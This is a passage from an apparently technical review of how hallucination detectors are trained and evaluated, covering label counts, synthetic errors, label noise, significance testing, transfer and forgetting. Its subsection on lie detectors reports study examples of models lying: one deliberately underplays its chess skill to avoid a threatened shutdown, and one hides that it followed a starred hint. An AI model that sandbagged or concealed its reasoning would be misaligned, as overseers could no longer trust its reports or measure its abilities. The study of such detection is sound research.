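They conclude that about 5,000 examples are enough for a usable detector. Calling it usable seems generous, because half of the examples are hallucinated and a detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.67. The score of 0.01 is also odd, because it means the detector flagged almost nothing. One possible cause is too little training. If every run made three passes through its data in batches of 16, as the main experiment did, the smallest run had about 390 weight updates and the largest about 3,900. The curve would then reflect the amount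 of training as well as the number of labels, and a longer run on 2,100 examples might have done much better.

The kind of example labelled can matter more than the number. Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B with increasing numbers of either short trivia answers or long answers, using three training runs at each size. When they tested on long answers, the probes trained on short ones improved with more data but stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind those trained on long ones at every size. When they tested on short answers, the probes trained on long ones were less than 0.05 behind. Short answers take much less work to label, but within the range they tested, no number of them replaced labelled long answers.

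In other studies, performance levels off at different points. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its detectors' gains on four mathematical benchmarks slowed sharply after about half of the training data. In *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a probe on a model that reads images and text reached an AUROC of 0.936 with 50 labelled tokens of each class and 0.969 with all of the roughly 2,400. The standard deviation across runs and test subsets was 0.02 to 0.03, so much of that improvement may be noise.

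Comparing dataset sizes across studies is much riskier, because the model and the task change along with the number of labels. Qin and colleagues gained about 6 points from some 1,900 claims, while Obeso and colleagues gained almost nothing from 10,000 sentences. Comparing these two results directly could give the false impression that using more labels reduces the gain.

The same problem can arise within one paper. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for Qwen-2.5-7B on 2,000 of that model's own responses, and it reached an AUROC of 0.895 on LongFact. Their probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 25,000 responses from five models and reached 0.894. Because the two probes sit on different models and each judged its own model's answers, we can't conclude from the similar scores that the extra 23,000 responses were useless.

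The starting model can also matter a lot. With the same 484 labelled biomedical claims, Chundru and Biswas got an AUROC of 0.58 from DeBERTa and 0.81 from PubMedBERT, an encoder already trained on biomedical papers. The test had only 106 claims, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Writing the errors to order

A team with too few labels can train on synthetic errors instead. *MiniCheck* provides the best evidence for this approach in source-based detection. Half of its 14,000 synthetic examples come from writing documents around a claim. For the other half, GPT-4 summarises part of a real article in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from that part one at a time, and an automatic check finds which facts in the summary the remaining text no longer supports.

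*MiniCheck* adds to these 21,000 examples from ANLI, an older dataset about whether one text follows from another. The largest detector averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy across ten human-labelled datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% when prompted, at more than 400 times the cost. The detector had no advantage from recognising the kind of synthetic error it was trained on, because people labelled the test data and nobody planted the errors in it.

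Without the synthetic examples, the score was 59.9%. Adding half of them (7,000) raised it by about 12 points, to 71.5% or 72.7% depending on which half was used. Adding the other 7,000 raised it by only 2 or 3 more points.

How the examples were made mattered at least as much as their number. The same base model scored 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples. A simpler recipe, which asked GPT-4 directly for documents that did or did not support a claim, failed to teach the intended skill with the same number of examples, 7,000. The 14,000 examples also share only about 3,400 distinct claims, so the count slightly overstates how varied the data is.

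Xu and colleagues relied more on volume, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on 90,172 examples to build their detector, HAD. About a third of the examples were correct outputs, and GPT-4o had inserted an error into each of the rest. On their own test set, which they checked by hand, HAD told hallucinated outputs from correct ones with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o when its prompt included definitions of the error types and two solved examples. However, the test errors were produced in the same way as the training errors, which probably favoured HAD. Xu and colleagues give no score for Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the 89.1% came from fine-tuning. On FaithBench, a set of summaries by recent models, HAD's balanced accuracy was 51.9%, close to chance. A version trained only to give a yes/no verdict reached 57.7%.

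Training on 90,000 examples did not make up for the knowledge HAD lacked. Xu and colleagues included about 9,000 examples of each type of factual error, more than of any other kind, but HAD's F1 was only 0.36 on errors of factual recall and 0.27 on errors of factual inference, such as confusing two events. It often accepted these errors as correct. Adding a relevant Wikipedia passage to the input raised F1 to 0.52 on inference errors, but only to 0.38 on recall errors. For these errors, a search tool may help more than additional labels.

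Synthetic errors can also be too easy to spot. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) reports that a fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks of errors that models had made without being asked to. HaluEval has more examples (20,000, against 989 and 3,224), and a larger share of them are hallucinated, which raises F1, but these differences probably don't explain a gap of 30 points.

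Chundru and Biswas found a more direct sign of the problem. When they removed the source text from HaluEval's question-answering examples, their detector's F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it can hardly have been checking those answers against the source. They suggest that it relied on implausible names and numbers in the planted answers, though it may also have learned patterns in ChatGPT's writing. Neither would help much with real errors. For summaries, removing the source lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.73, so the detector did use the source there.

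### What wrong labels do

Synthetic labels are sometimes wrong, because the model that writes the examples may not follow its instructions. In *MiniCheck*, three authors checked 80 training examples and judged that 80% of the labels were right for one generation method and 78% for the other. Their individual judgements matched the verdict they later agreed on only 85% and 88% of the time. Xu and colleagues checked 1,240 synthetic outputs, and only 66% met all their criteria, although some of the rest may have contained a real error of the wrong type. Both datasets still produced useful detectors. When Xu and colleagues trained a model without their automatic quality filter, its average F1 over the error types was 75.7%, against 76.3% with the filter.

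A detector can tolerate a good deal of label noise if the mistakes are random. Suppose an annotator flips 16% of the labels at random. A clear hallucination then has an 84% chance of being labelled "hallucinated", and a clearly grounded item has a 16% chance. With enough examples, a detector learns less extreme scores but still puts the items in the right order. The difference between those two chances has shrunk from 1 to 0.68, so as a rough rule the detector needs $1/0.68^2$, or about 2.2, times as many labels.

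Systematic labelling mistakes are worse than random ones, because a detector can learn them as if they were part of the task. Chen and colleagues found that noise that depended on an example's content significantly hindered detection, unlike random noise. More labels from the same source would only repeat the mistakes.

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) tested how small models respond to bad training data, though not in hallucination detection. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, they fine-tuned 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on instructions and answers, corrupting 25% to 100% of the answers. When a quarter of the answers were spelled backwards, accuracy fell almost to zero, even after the researchers reversed the output to restore the normal spelling. With answers taken from unrelated questions, accuracy declined gradually from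 about 80% to zero as the share of such answers grew. With fluent answers that contradicted the instruction, accuracy was still about 25% at high levels of contamination.

These percentages come from models that were answering questions rather than judging answers, so they don't carry over to detectors. A wrong "True" or "False" label is most like the fluent wrong answers, because only its content is wrong, not its format. Scaria and colleagues found that larger models learned that kind of corruption more readily. If the same holds for detectors, a more capable base model wouldn't protect against systematic labelling mistakes.

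The automatic labels of Obeso and colleagues show how much noise a realistic pipeline can introduce. They agreed with a human checker on 84% of items, but the sample had only 50 items, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. In the test with planted errors, the pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and also flagged 15.8% of the grounded items. It correctly labelled every planted error it picked out for checking, but it left the other 19.4% unlabelled. In real data, such errors would drop out of the test.

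Suppose those rates apply to 500 hallucinated and 500 grounded items. The pipeline labels 403 of the hallucinated items correctly and wrongly flags 79 grounded ones, so 16% of its 482 "hallucinated" labels are wrong. A flawless detector would give those 79 items the same low score as every other grounded item, so its AUROC against the pipeline's labels would be $(403 + 79/2)/482$, or 0.92. If only 200 of the 1,000 items were hallucinated, 44% of the "hallucinated" labels would be wrong and the flawless detector's AUROC would be 0.78.

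The LoRA probes scored about 0.90 on LongFact against labels of this kind. At these error rates, even a perfect detector would score lower unless hallucinations were nearly as common as grounded items. This may be because the pipeline makes fewer false alarms on real responses than in the planted test, or because the probes learned to predict some of the pipeline's mistakes.

Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 responses, and the probes' AUROC rose by about 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring, because probes that had mainly learned the first labeller's quirks should have scored lower. However, both labellers are models from the same company and used the same search procedure, so they may share some quirks.

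Labels for short answers can be cleaner. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports 95.3% agreement between GPT-5 mini and human labels on 1,853 answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. That figure excludes 147 answers that the model first judged hallucinated and then, on a second look, factual. A labeller can also apply the wrong rule consistently. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds, using 900 human-labelled question-answer pairs, that when labels are based on strict agreement with a reference text, most of the errors are factually correct answers flagged as hallucinations.

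Errors in the test labels can change which detector or model ranks higher. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the labels of a benchmark for hallucinated objects in images, and the ranking of models by F1 changed considerably. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) recommends comparing a new automatic labeller's results with published accuracy figures before trusting it to rank detectors.

### How far to trust a small lead

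Even with perfect labels, a small test set gives an imprecise score. Qin and colleagues kept 10% of their 2,711 claims for testing, or about 271. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ claims, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{271}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points. A different sample of 271 claims could easily have moved the fine-tuned model's 76.1% to 73.5% or 78.7%. Its lead of 1.7 points over the probe is therefore within chance on that test alone.

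The formula is for plain accuracy, but it also works for balanced accuracy when half of the claims are hallucinated. If only 9% were hallucinated, as in the pilot, the test would contain about 23 hallucinated claims and the standard error of balanced accuracy would be nearly 5 points.

Fine-tuning leads the probe by 1.2 to 2.4 points in all five combinations of model and dataset, which is the best evidence that its advantage is real. If the two methods were equally good and the results were independent, fine-tuning would have a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five. But the results are not independent, because four use the LongFact prompts and all five share a labelling procedure, a training set-up and a limited choice of inputs for the probe. Anything in that shared design that favoured fine-tuning would favour it in all five. The pattern makes a small real advantage likely in this set-up,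 but is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning and probes in general.

A paired test would make better use of the same claims. Both detectors judge every claim, so the test compares them only on the claims where one is right and the other is wrong. Suppose there are 25 such claims, and the fine-tuned detector is right on 15 and the probe on 10, a lead of five claims, or 1.8 points. Two equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven 42% of the time. If they disagreed on only five claims and the fine-tuned detector was right on all five, the figure would be 6%. That is the lowest possible figure for a five-claim lead, so a lead of that size always misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

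If the two methods disagreed on about 9% of claims, as in the first case, a 1.7-point lead would need roughly 1,300 test claims to reach twice its standard error. That is almost half of everything Qin and colleagues labelled. They report a p-value below 0.01 for RATE-FT's larger lead over plain fine-tuning, but none for plain fine-tuning's lead over the probe.

*MiniCheck* uses another paired method, the bootstrap. It builds 1,000 new test sets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and compares the detectors on each. If one detector scores higher on nearly all of them, its lead probably doesn't depend on a few favourable examples.

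Neither method accounts for randomness in training. The random seed determines details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of a probe or adapter, so a different seed gives a somewhat different detector. The choice of examples in a small training set also affects the detector. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) repeated its training with random subsets of 5 to 100 labelled responses. For most models, accuracy and consistency improved over the first 30 to 50 labels, then levelled off.

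Repeating the training with different seeds and subsets shows how large this variation is, and a lead smaller than the variation is not a good reason to choose one method over another. Chundru and Biswas give an F1 of 0.95 for the full training set in their learning curve but 0.915 in their main results. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether the seed or something else in the set-up caused the difference. Xu and colleagues gained 0.6 points from filtering their data, but that result also seems to rest on one training run with each dataset, and another seed might reverse it.

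## Do the gains hold on other kinds of data?

Fine-tuned detectors tend to lose much of their advantage on data from a different source, and some do worse there than the same model before training. Nearly all the gains so far come from in-distribution tests, in which the test data is of the same kind as the training data. In the one out-of-distribution test already mentioned, Qin and colleagues trained on LongFact claims and tested on biographies, and fine-tuning was no better than a prompt that let the model reason. Other studies have found larger failures. The main exception is a group of detectors that score each name and date in a long answer, which also worked on medical questions and mathematics.

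### From one dataset to another

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on HaluEval and on MedHallu, a set of medical questions with hallucinated answers. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another. They trained on 17,000 pairs of outputs from the two datasets combined, and also on each dataset alone. The table shows the F1 scores.

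| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| MedHallu only | 0.729 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval only | 0.675 | 0.793 |
| Both | 0.759 | 0.733 |

Training on MedHallu alone lowered the model's accuracy on HaluEval from 73.2% with no training to 59.3%. Training on HaluEval alone raised F1 on MedHallu from 0.499 to 0.675. Pandit and colleagues count this as poor transfer too, because training on MedHallu gave 0.729, but a team with no medical labels would still have gained something. Part of that gain may just come from the model flagging more answers. Judging by its F1 and precision, the untrained model missed about six in ten of MedHallu's hallucinated answers, so almost any training that made it flag more would have raised its F1.

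The model trained on both datasets did well on MedHallu but barely beat the untrained model on HaluEval. (The paper's main results give its HaluEval score as 0.753, but the accuracy and precision reported with it are consistent with 0.733.) On three question-answering datasets outside the training data, its accuracy was 2.5 to 6.4 points above the untrained model's, which was only 52% to 56%. The smallest gain was on PubMedQA, the source of MedHallu's questions.

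Gains can also shrink from one part of a dataset to another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers*, fine-tuned models on 4,000 HaluEval questions and 4,000 versions altered to be misleading. For the three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy at judging HaluEval's answers by 5.5 to 7.8 points, but its summaries by only 0.6 to 3.8 points and its dialogues by less than 2. Training in stages, first to spot a misleading question, then to correct it and then to answer it, transferred better. It raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on summaries from 50.0% to 62.7%, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 53.8%. The test is indirect because the training used faulty questions rather than faulty answers, but it fits the RATE-FT result that practice at correcting errors helps a detector.

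*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tests whether fine-tuned detectors also improve on datasets that other researchers built. Its own benchmark, HaluCheck, contains passages, answers and transcripts of agents (models that plan and call software tools over several steps), with errors inserted by language models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with LoRA on Chinese text, English text and English agent transcripts, using 2,500 hallucinated and 2,500 correct examples of each. Detection improved consistently on new examples from HaluCheck. On the outside datasets, it improved substantially for Chinese text but got worse for English text and agent transcripts.

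The researchers suggest that the outside datasets contain different types of error in more complex contexts. The usual contrast between planted and natural errors can't explain the drop on English text, because a language model also wrote the wrong answers in that outside test. Fine-tuning may have erased some knowledge that the detector needed, or the English training data may have contained a misleading clue. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text poorly. It was 12.14 for the hallucinated English texts and 11.05 for the clean ones, while the Chinese figures were almost equal, at 16.74 and 16.67. The researchers regard both pairs as close, but a detector could still have learned to notice slightly odd wording in English, which would help little with errors from another source. Nobody has tested this, and the match with the transfer results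 may be a coincidence.

### Shortcuts

Relying on odd wording would be shortcut learning. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), following Geirhos and colleagues, describes this as using a superficial feature that predicts the label instead of the signal the task is about. Training doesn't prevent it, because the loss depends only on whether the output matches the label. If odd wording and factual error always occur together in the training data, a detector that has learned either one gets the same loss. Test data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so the test score doesn't reveal the problem.

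Small datasets also contain accidental shortcuts. Suppose a text has 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features, each as random as a coin toss. With ten labelled examples, any one feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so we would expect about one of the thousand to do so. With a few hundred examples, such matches practically disappear. But more labels from the same source only reinforce a shortcut that comes from how the dataset was built, because it appears in every new example.

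Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut of this kind in RAGTruth. One of RAGTruth's three tasks is to describe a business from a record in JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks. Models hallucinate far more on this task than on the other two. In the test responses from Llama-2 7B, 123 of 150 business descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 52 of 150 answers to questions and 51 of 150 news summaries.

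A "naïve classifier" that flags every business description and nothing else therefore looks capable, with an AUROC of 0.71. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated responses (54%) and correctly passes 197 of the 224 grounded ones (88%). ReDeEP, a detector that Dubanowska and colleagues treat as the state of the art, uses the model's internal activity to estimate how much a response draws on the source and how much on the model's own memory. It scored 0.73 to 0.75 on the same data. When each task was scored separately, the version that scored 0.73 overall reached only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions, the last of which is worse than guessing.

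This doesn't prove that ReDeEP responds to JSON, but detectors that read hidden states can detect it. A linear probe on Llama-2 7B's last layer separated the JSON prompts from the rest perfectly. A similar probe trained to detect hallucinations scored 0.80 on the three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each separately. The RAGTruth paper reports results by task, which avoids the problem. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naïve classifier of this kind and testing it on a different dataset from the one used for training or tuning.

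They also ran such a test, using Llama-2 7B's answers to questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Detectors fitted to RAGTruth did little better than chance. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52, and the best of the five methods, a small neural network called SAPLMA, 0.55. Training only on RAGTruth's question-answering examples, which look most like SQuAD, gave 0.49 to 0.51 for the four methods tested that way.

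This is strong evidence against those particular detectors, but weaker evidence that no detector based on activations can transfer. Some of the detectors performed poorly even on the kind of data they were trained on. In a comparison across RAGTruth's tasks, the linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 when trained and tested on the same task. The datasets were also labelled differently. People marked unsupported passages in RAGTruth, while a language model compared each SQuAD answer with a reference answer. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may transfer between particular datasets, or for a narrower definition of hallucination.

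Transfer can be uneven even within one subject, such as medicine. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained detectors on BioMistral-7B's answers to four medical datasets. A detector trained on the artificially generated part of PubMedQA scored 0.954 on more data from that part and 0.737 on the expert-labelled part. On two sets of medical exam questions, it scored 0.499 and 0.474, no better than guessing. A detector trained on one of the exam sets scored 0.661 on that set but 0.774 on the artificial part of PubMedQA. An out-of-distribution score can therefore be higher than the in-distribution one if the new test is easier. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that detectors based on individual neurons transferred so poorly between subjects that it recommends new labels and retraining for each subject.

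### What happened with lies

These detectors read activations from frozen models, so fine-tuned detectors won't necessarily fail in the same way. The most detailed transfer test of fine-tuning is on lie detection, a related but different task. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it is false and contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. A hallucination need not contradict anything the model believes, so a lie detector may need to recognise a conflict between a statement and a belief, while a closed-book hallucination detector needs to recognise missing or wrong knowledge.

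The training method is close to the one for hallucinations. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models with LoRA to answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per fold, and tested on the other half. In one type, a model playing a company representative denied an embarrassing fact. In another, a model understated its skill at chess because the prompt threatened to shut it down if it played too well. In a third, a model chose the multiple-choice answer marked with a star but never mentioned the star in its explanation.

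On the lie types included in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others, it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely above what the same model achieved with a prompt. Further passes through the training data did not close the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. A team that tested only on lie types from the training data would see the large improvement but miss the weaker results on other types.

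The few cases of good transfer were between settings that looked alike. Training on examples in which a model denied being able to produce ASCII pictures (made of text characters) helped with the chess examples, since in both the model claims it can't do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, such as a denial of ability or agreement with the user.

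They offer several reasons why there may have been little else to learn. A model that follows the star may have no access to that fact when it writes its explanation, in which case training on its verdicts would not help it confess. A model playing a spokesperson may temporarily represent different beliefs, which would make the "lie" label wrong. The labels were also difficult to get right, and a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them. Poor labels can't be the only problem, though, since the detectors predicted the labels of familiar lie types very well.

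Combining several types of lie in the training data did not improve transfer to new types. The MedHallu and HaluEval results are consistent with this. Training on both datasets gave a good score on MedHallu and a fair one on HaluEval, but both test sets resembled part of the training data. Adding a second dataset can help a detector on that dataset without preparing it for a third. Hopkins and colleagues tested only LoRA and verdicts without reasoning, so other kinds of fine-tuning might transfer better.

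### When hallucinations become rarer or more common

A detector can also fail because the new data contains a different share of hallucinations, even if the errors look the same. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines 6,461 examples from six human-labelled datasets and tests existing detectors on them. The table shows their F1 for finding the hallucinated words. The RAGTruth model is a Llama-2 13B fine-tuned on RAGTruth, and LettuceDetect is an encoder trained on the same data. The PsiloQA model is the encoder trained on synthetic errors in *When Models Lie, We Learn*.

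| Test data | Hallucinated words | RAGTruth model | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA model | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, summaries | 3% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth, questions | 4% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| FAVABench, questions | 14% | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| FaithBench, summaries | 15% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Mu-SHROOM, questions | 33% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
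| Zhou, summaries | 47% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The two detectors trained on RAGTruth score much higher than the prompted model on RAGTruth but mostly lower on other datasets. Huang and Lane found that trained detectors tend to reproduce the hallucination rate of their training data. RAGTruth's summaries contain few hallucinated words, and the model trained on them flagged too little in FaithBench and in the Zhou summaries. In the PsiloQA training set, 96% of examples contain a hallucination, and the detector trained on it flagged far too much wherever hallucinations were rare.

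The scoring seems to make this effect larger. Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each response and then average, so that a response with no hallucinations scores 1 if the detector flags nothing and 0 if it flags a single word. Most of RAGTruth's summaries and answers are clean, so a detector that seldom flags anything scores well on them even if it is bad at finding errors, while the PsiloQA model scores close to zero. The datasets also have different rules about how many words to mark around an error, so a detector trained on one set of rules is at a disadvantage on another. The drop from 0.84 to 0.32 on summaries therefore reflects changes in how often hallucinations occur and how they are marked, as well as a loss of skill. The prompted model faces the same changes but drops only from 0.54 to 0.39.

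The best threshold depends on the hallucination rate, even for methods that don't train a detector. *HalluScan* (2026) chose the threshold with the best F1 in one subject area and applied it in others. In its data, 93% of science answers were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of common-sense answers. Thresholds from areas with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in similar areas, but only 0.06 on the common-sense questions.

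A little arithmetic shows how much the rate matters. The LoRA probes of Obeso and colleagues catch about 70% of the hallucinated names, dates and similar items in long answers if the threshold lets them wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. Suppose a detector with those two rates checks 1,000 items:

| | Half are hallucinated | 5% are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated items | 500 | 50 |
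| Caught | 350 | 35 |
| Grounded items wrongly flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 350/400 = 87.5% | 35/130 = 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but in the second almost three in four of its flags are wrong. In general, if $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false positive rate and $\pi$ the share of hallucinated items, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

If 5% of items are hallucinated, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 3.7%, with no loss of recall, for half of the flags to be right. Many of these studies use balanced test sets, which don't show how many flags would be wrong when hallucinations are rare.

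If only the rate has changed, the remedy is cheap. Suppose a detector gives well-calibrated scores on data where a share $\pi$ of items is hallucinated, and somebody wants to use it where the share is $\pi'$. The corrected score $p'$ follows from the original score $p$ by rescaling the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If a detector is trained on data in which 96% of examples are hallucinated and then used where 5% are, the odds of hallucination fall from 24:1 to 1:19. Correcting for this change turns an original score of 0.96 into 0.05, because each score describes an item that is no more suspicious than average in its setting. A corrected score of 0.5 requires an original score of about 0.998. The correction needs only an estimate of the new rate, which a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting would usually provide.

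Rescaling does not change the order of the scores, so it can't help a detector that has learned a shortcut. AUROC does not depend on the rate, so a change in rate alone can't explain why the RAGTruth detectors fell to an AUROC of about 0.5 on SQuAD or why the lie detectors stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 on new types.

### Where transfer worked

Obeso and colleagues got much better results when they tested their probes on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that they had kept out of training. The LoRA probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.91 for Llama-3.3-70B, about the same as on LongFact. The linear probes also did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 on HealthBench.

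However, HealthBench resembles the training data in two ways. The training questions included medical topics, and the same automatic procedure labelled the same kinds of item in both datasets. If the probes had learned some of that procedure's mistakes, the HealthBench scores would not show it.

Mathematics is a bigger change, because solutions to problems from the MATH dataset contain no names or citations to check, and the label is whether the answer is right. The LoRA probes scored 0.88 for both models, and the linear probes 0.85 and 0.86. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.85 and 0.79 with no training on labels. The probes therefore found something that also accompanies mathematical errors, although for the smaller model the linear probe was no better than this untrained method. Solution length may explain part of these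 scores. Obeso and colleagues score a solution by its highest-scoring token, so a longer solution has more chances of a high score, and hard problems probably produce longer solutions as well as more mistakes.

The probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of five models on that model's own answers, then tested it on the other four models' answers. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B did about equally well whether its training answers came from Mistral or from Llama-3.1-8B. A team can therefore probably train on answers that somebody else has labelled, although short answers remain a poor substitute for long ones.

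*CHORD* (2026) reports that three types of detector dropped almost to chance when moved between 8-billion-parameter models from different companies. This need not contradict the result from Obeso and colleagues, because the two papers tested different kinds of transfer. Obeso and colleagues passed another model's text through the model on which they had trained the probe, so the probe's input always came from that same model. *CHORD* applied the trained detector directly to another model's hidden states. These are lists of numbers with the same length in all three models, but the hundredth number in one has no particular relation to the hundredth in another, so there was little reason to expect the detectors to work.

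More than one research group has found good transfer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) fitted a detector to trivia answers and tested it unchanged on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. AUROC averaged 0.72 to 0.73 and reached 0.85 for Mistral. These results are well above the near-chance results on SQuAD, though the average is still too low for a detector used on its own.

Obeso and colleagues used far more varied training data than most of the studies in which transfer failed. Variety alone did not help the lie detectors, so the type of label may matter more. When a label covers a whole response, a detector can use anything that differs between responses, such as the topic or a prompt in JSON. Labelling individual items prevents much of this, because one long answer usually contains both supported and hallucinated items, and a detector can't distinguish them by a feature the whole answer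 shares. No study has compared how well detectors transfer when trained on the same responses with each kind of label. Item labels would still allow some shortcuts. For example, if models invent citations more often than they get country names wrong, a probe can score well partly by recognising citations.

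## Does training a detector damage the model's general knowledge?

Training a detector can damage the model's general knowledge, and the damage can be large. In the most direct test, training Llama-3.1-8B as a hallucination detector, with no safeguard for its other abilities, lowered its MMLU accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. It is less clear how much of that drop was lost knowledge, and there is little evidence that the drop made the model a worse detector.

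### How training on one task harms others

*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) explains that catastrophic forgetting happens because fine-tuning updates a network's weights to suit the new task. The same weights process all text, so a change that improves one output also alters others.

Call the detector's loss on its labelled examples $L_D$, and the model's loss on everything else it can do $L_G$. A training step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_D$, where $\nabla L_D$ is the gradient (the direction in which the detector's loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, this step changes the general loss by

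$$\Delta L_G \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_G\cdot\nabla L_D$$

A step that improves the detector also improves general performance if the two gradients point in similar directions, but harms it if they point in opposing directions. Training can't avoid the harmful steps, because it has no general examples and never computes $\nabla L_G$. Later steps don't repair the damage, because a weight can drift far from its original value without raising $L_D$. Pretraining has also already brought $L_G$ close to a low point, where most sizeable changes to the weights raise it.

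Training a detector can lower a model's score for a fact that isn't in the training data, by an amount that depends on how much the hidden states of the two inputs overlap. Suppose a model has two weights, (2, −1), and a question about the fact produces the hidden state (1, 0). The score for the right answer is the dot product of the two, which is 2. A detection example has the hidden state (0.6, 0.8), and training lowers its score by subtracting half of that vector from the weights. The weights become (1.7, −1.4), and the fact's score drops to 1.7. After five such steps it is 0.5, and a wrong answer with a score of 1 would outscore it. If the detection example had produced the hidden state (0, 1), which has no overlap with (1, 0), the fact's score would have stayed at 2.

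LoRA limits these changes but doesn't confine them to detection. The layer adds its correction, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, for every input $x$, whether or not the text is related to hallucinations. The correction is guaranteed to be zero only for inputs orthogonal to all $r$ rows of $A$.

### What one detector lost

Obeso and colleagues measured the damage because their adapters stay attached while the model writes. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, to the same model with a LoRA probe trained without any penalty for changing the model's output.

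| | Unchanged model, linear probe | LoRA probe, no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 70.9% | 63.4% |
| Win rate against the unchanged model | 50% | 35.9% |
| KL divergence from the unchanged model | 0 | 0.105 |
| AUROC on LongFact | 0.854 | 0.894 |

Each MMLU score has a standard error of 0.4 points, so chance variation in the choice of questions can't explain the drop. But MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would produce a standard error of that size on their own, so the figure probably leaves out variation between training runs. Because MMLU questions have four options, guessing gets about 25% right, and the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy above that level.

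For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compared the two models' answers to prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests. The KL divergence is averaged over the tokens of the unchanged model's answers to 750 of these prompts. Assuming natural logarithms, a value of about 0.105 would result if two equally likely next tokens became 73% and 27% likely. The probabilities probably changed much less than that for most tokens and much more for a few.

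Some damage is unsurprising given the probe's design. The training loss covers only the probe's scores, not next-token prediction. Training changes the layers below the probe but leaves the last few layers, which prepare the model's output, frozen. Those layers then receive hidden states unlike the ones they learned to work with. The table shows the damage when a team takes no precautions. A penalty on changes to the model's output can prevent nearly all of it.

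The result also reflects training on a lot of data, since the AUROC figures match those of the probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 responses. A team with a thousand labels would make fewer weight updates and might do less harm, unless it repeated the same examples many times. The result also comes from a LoRA probe, and fine-tuning a model to write "True" or "False" could damage different abilities.

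A second measurement of this kind for a hallucination detector is hard to find, but there is plenty of evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning. *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) cites one study in which a fine-tuned model did worse than the original model on several tasks, and another in which models lost general ability while learning to act as agents.

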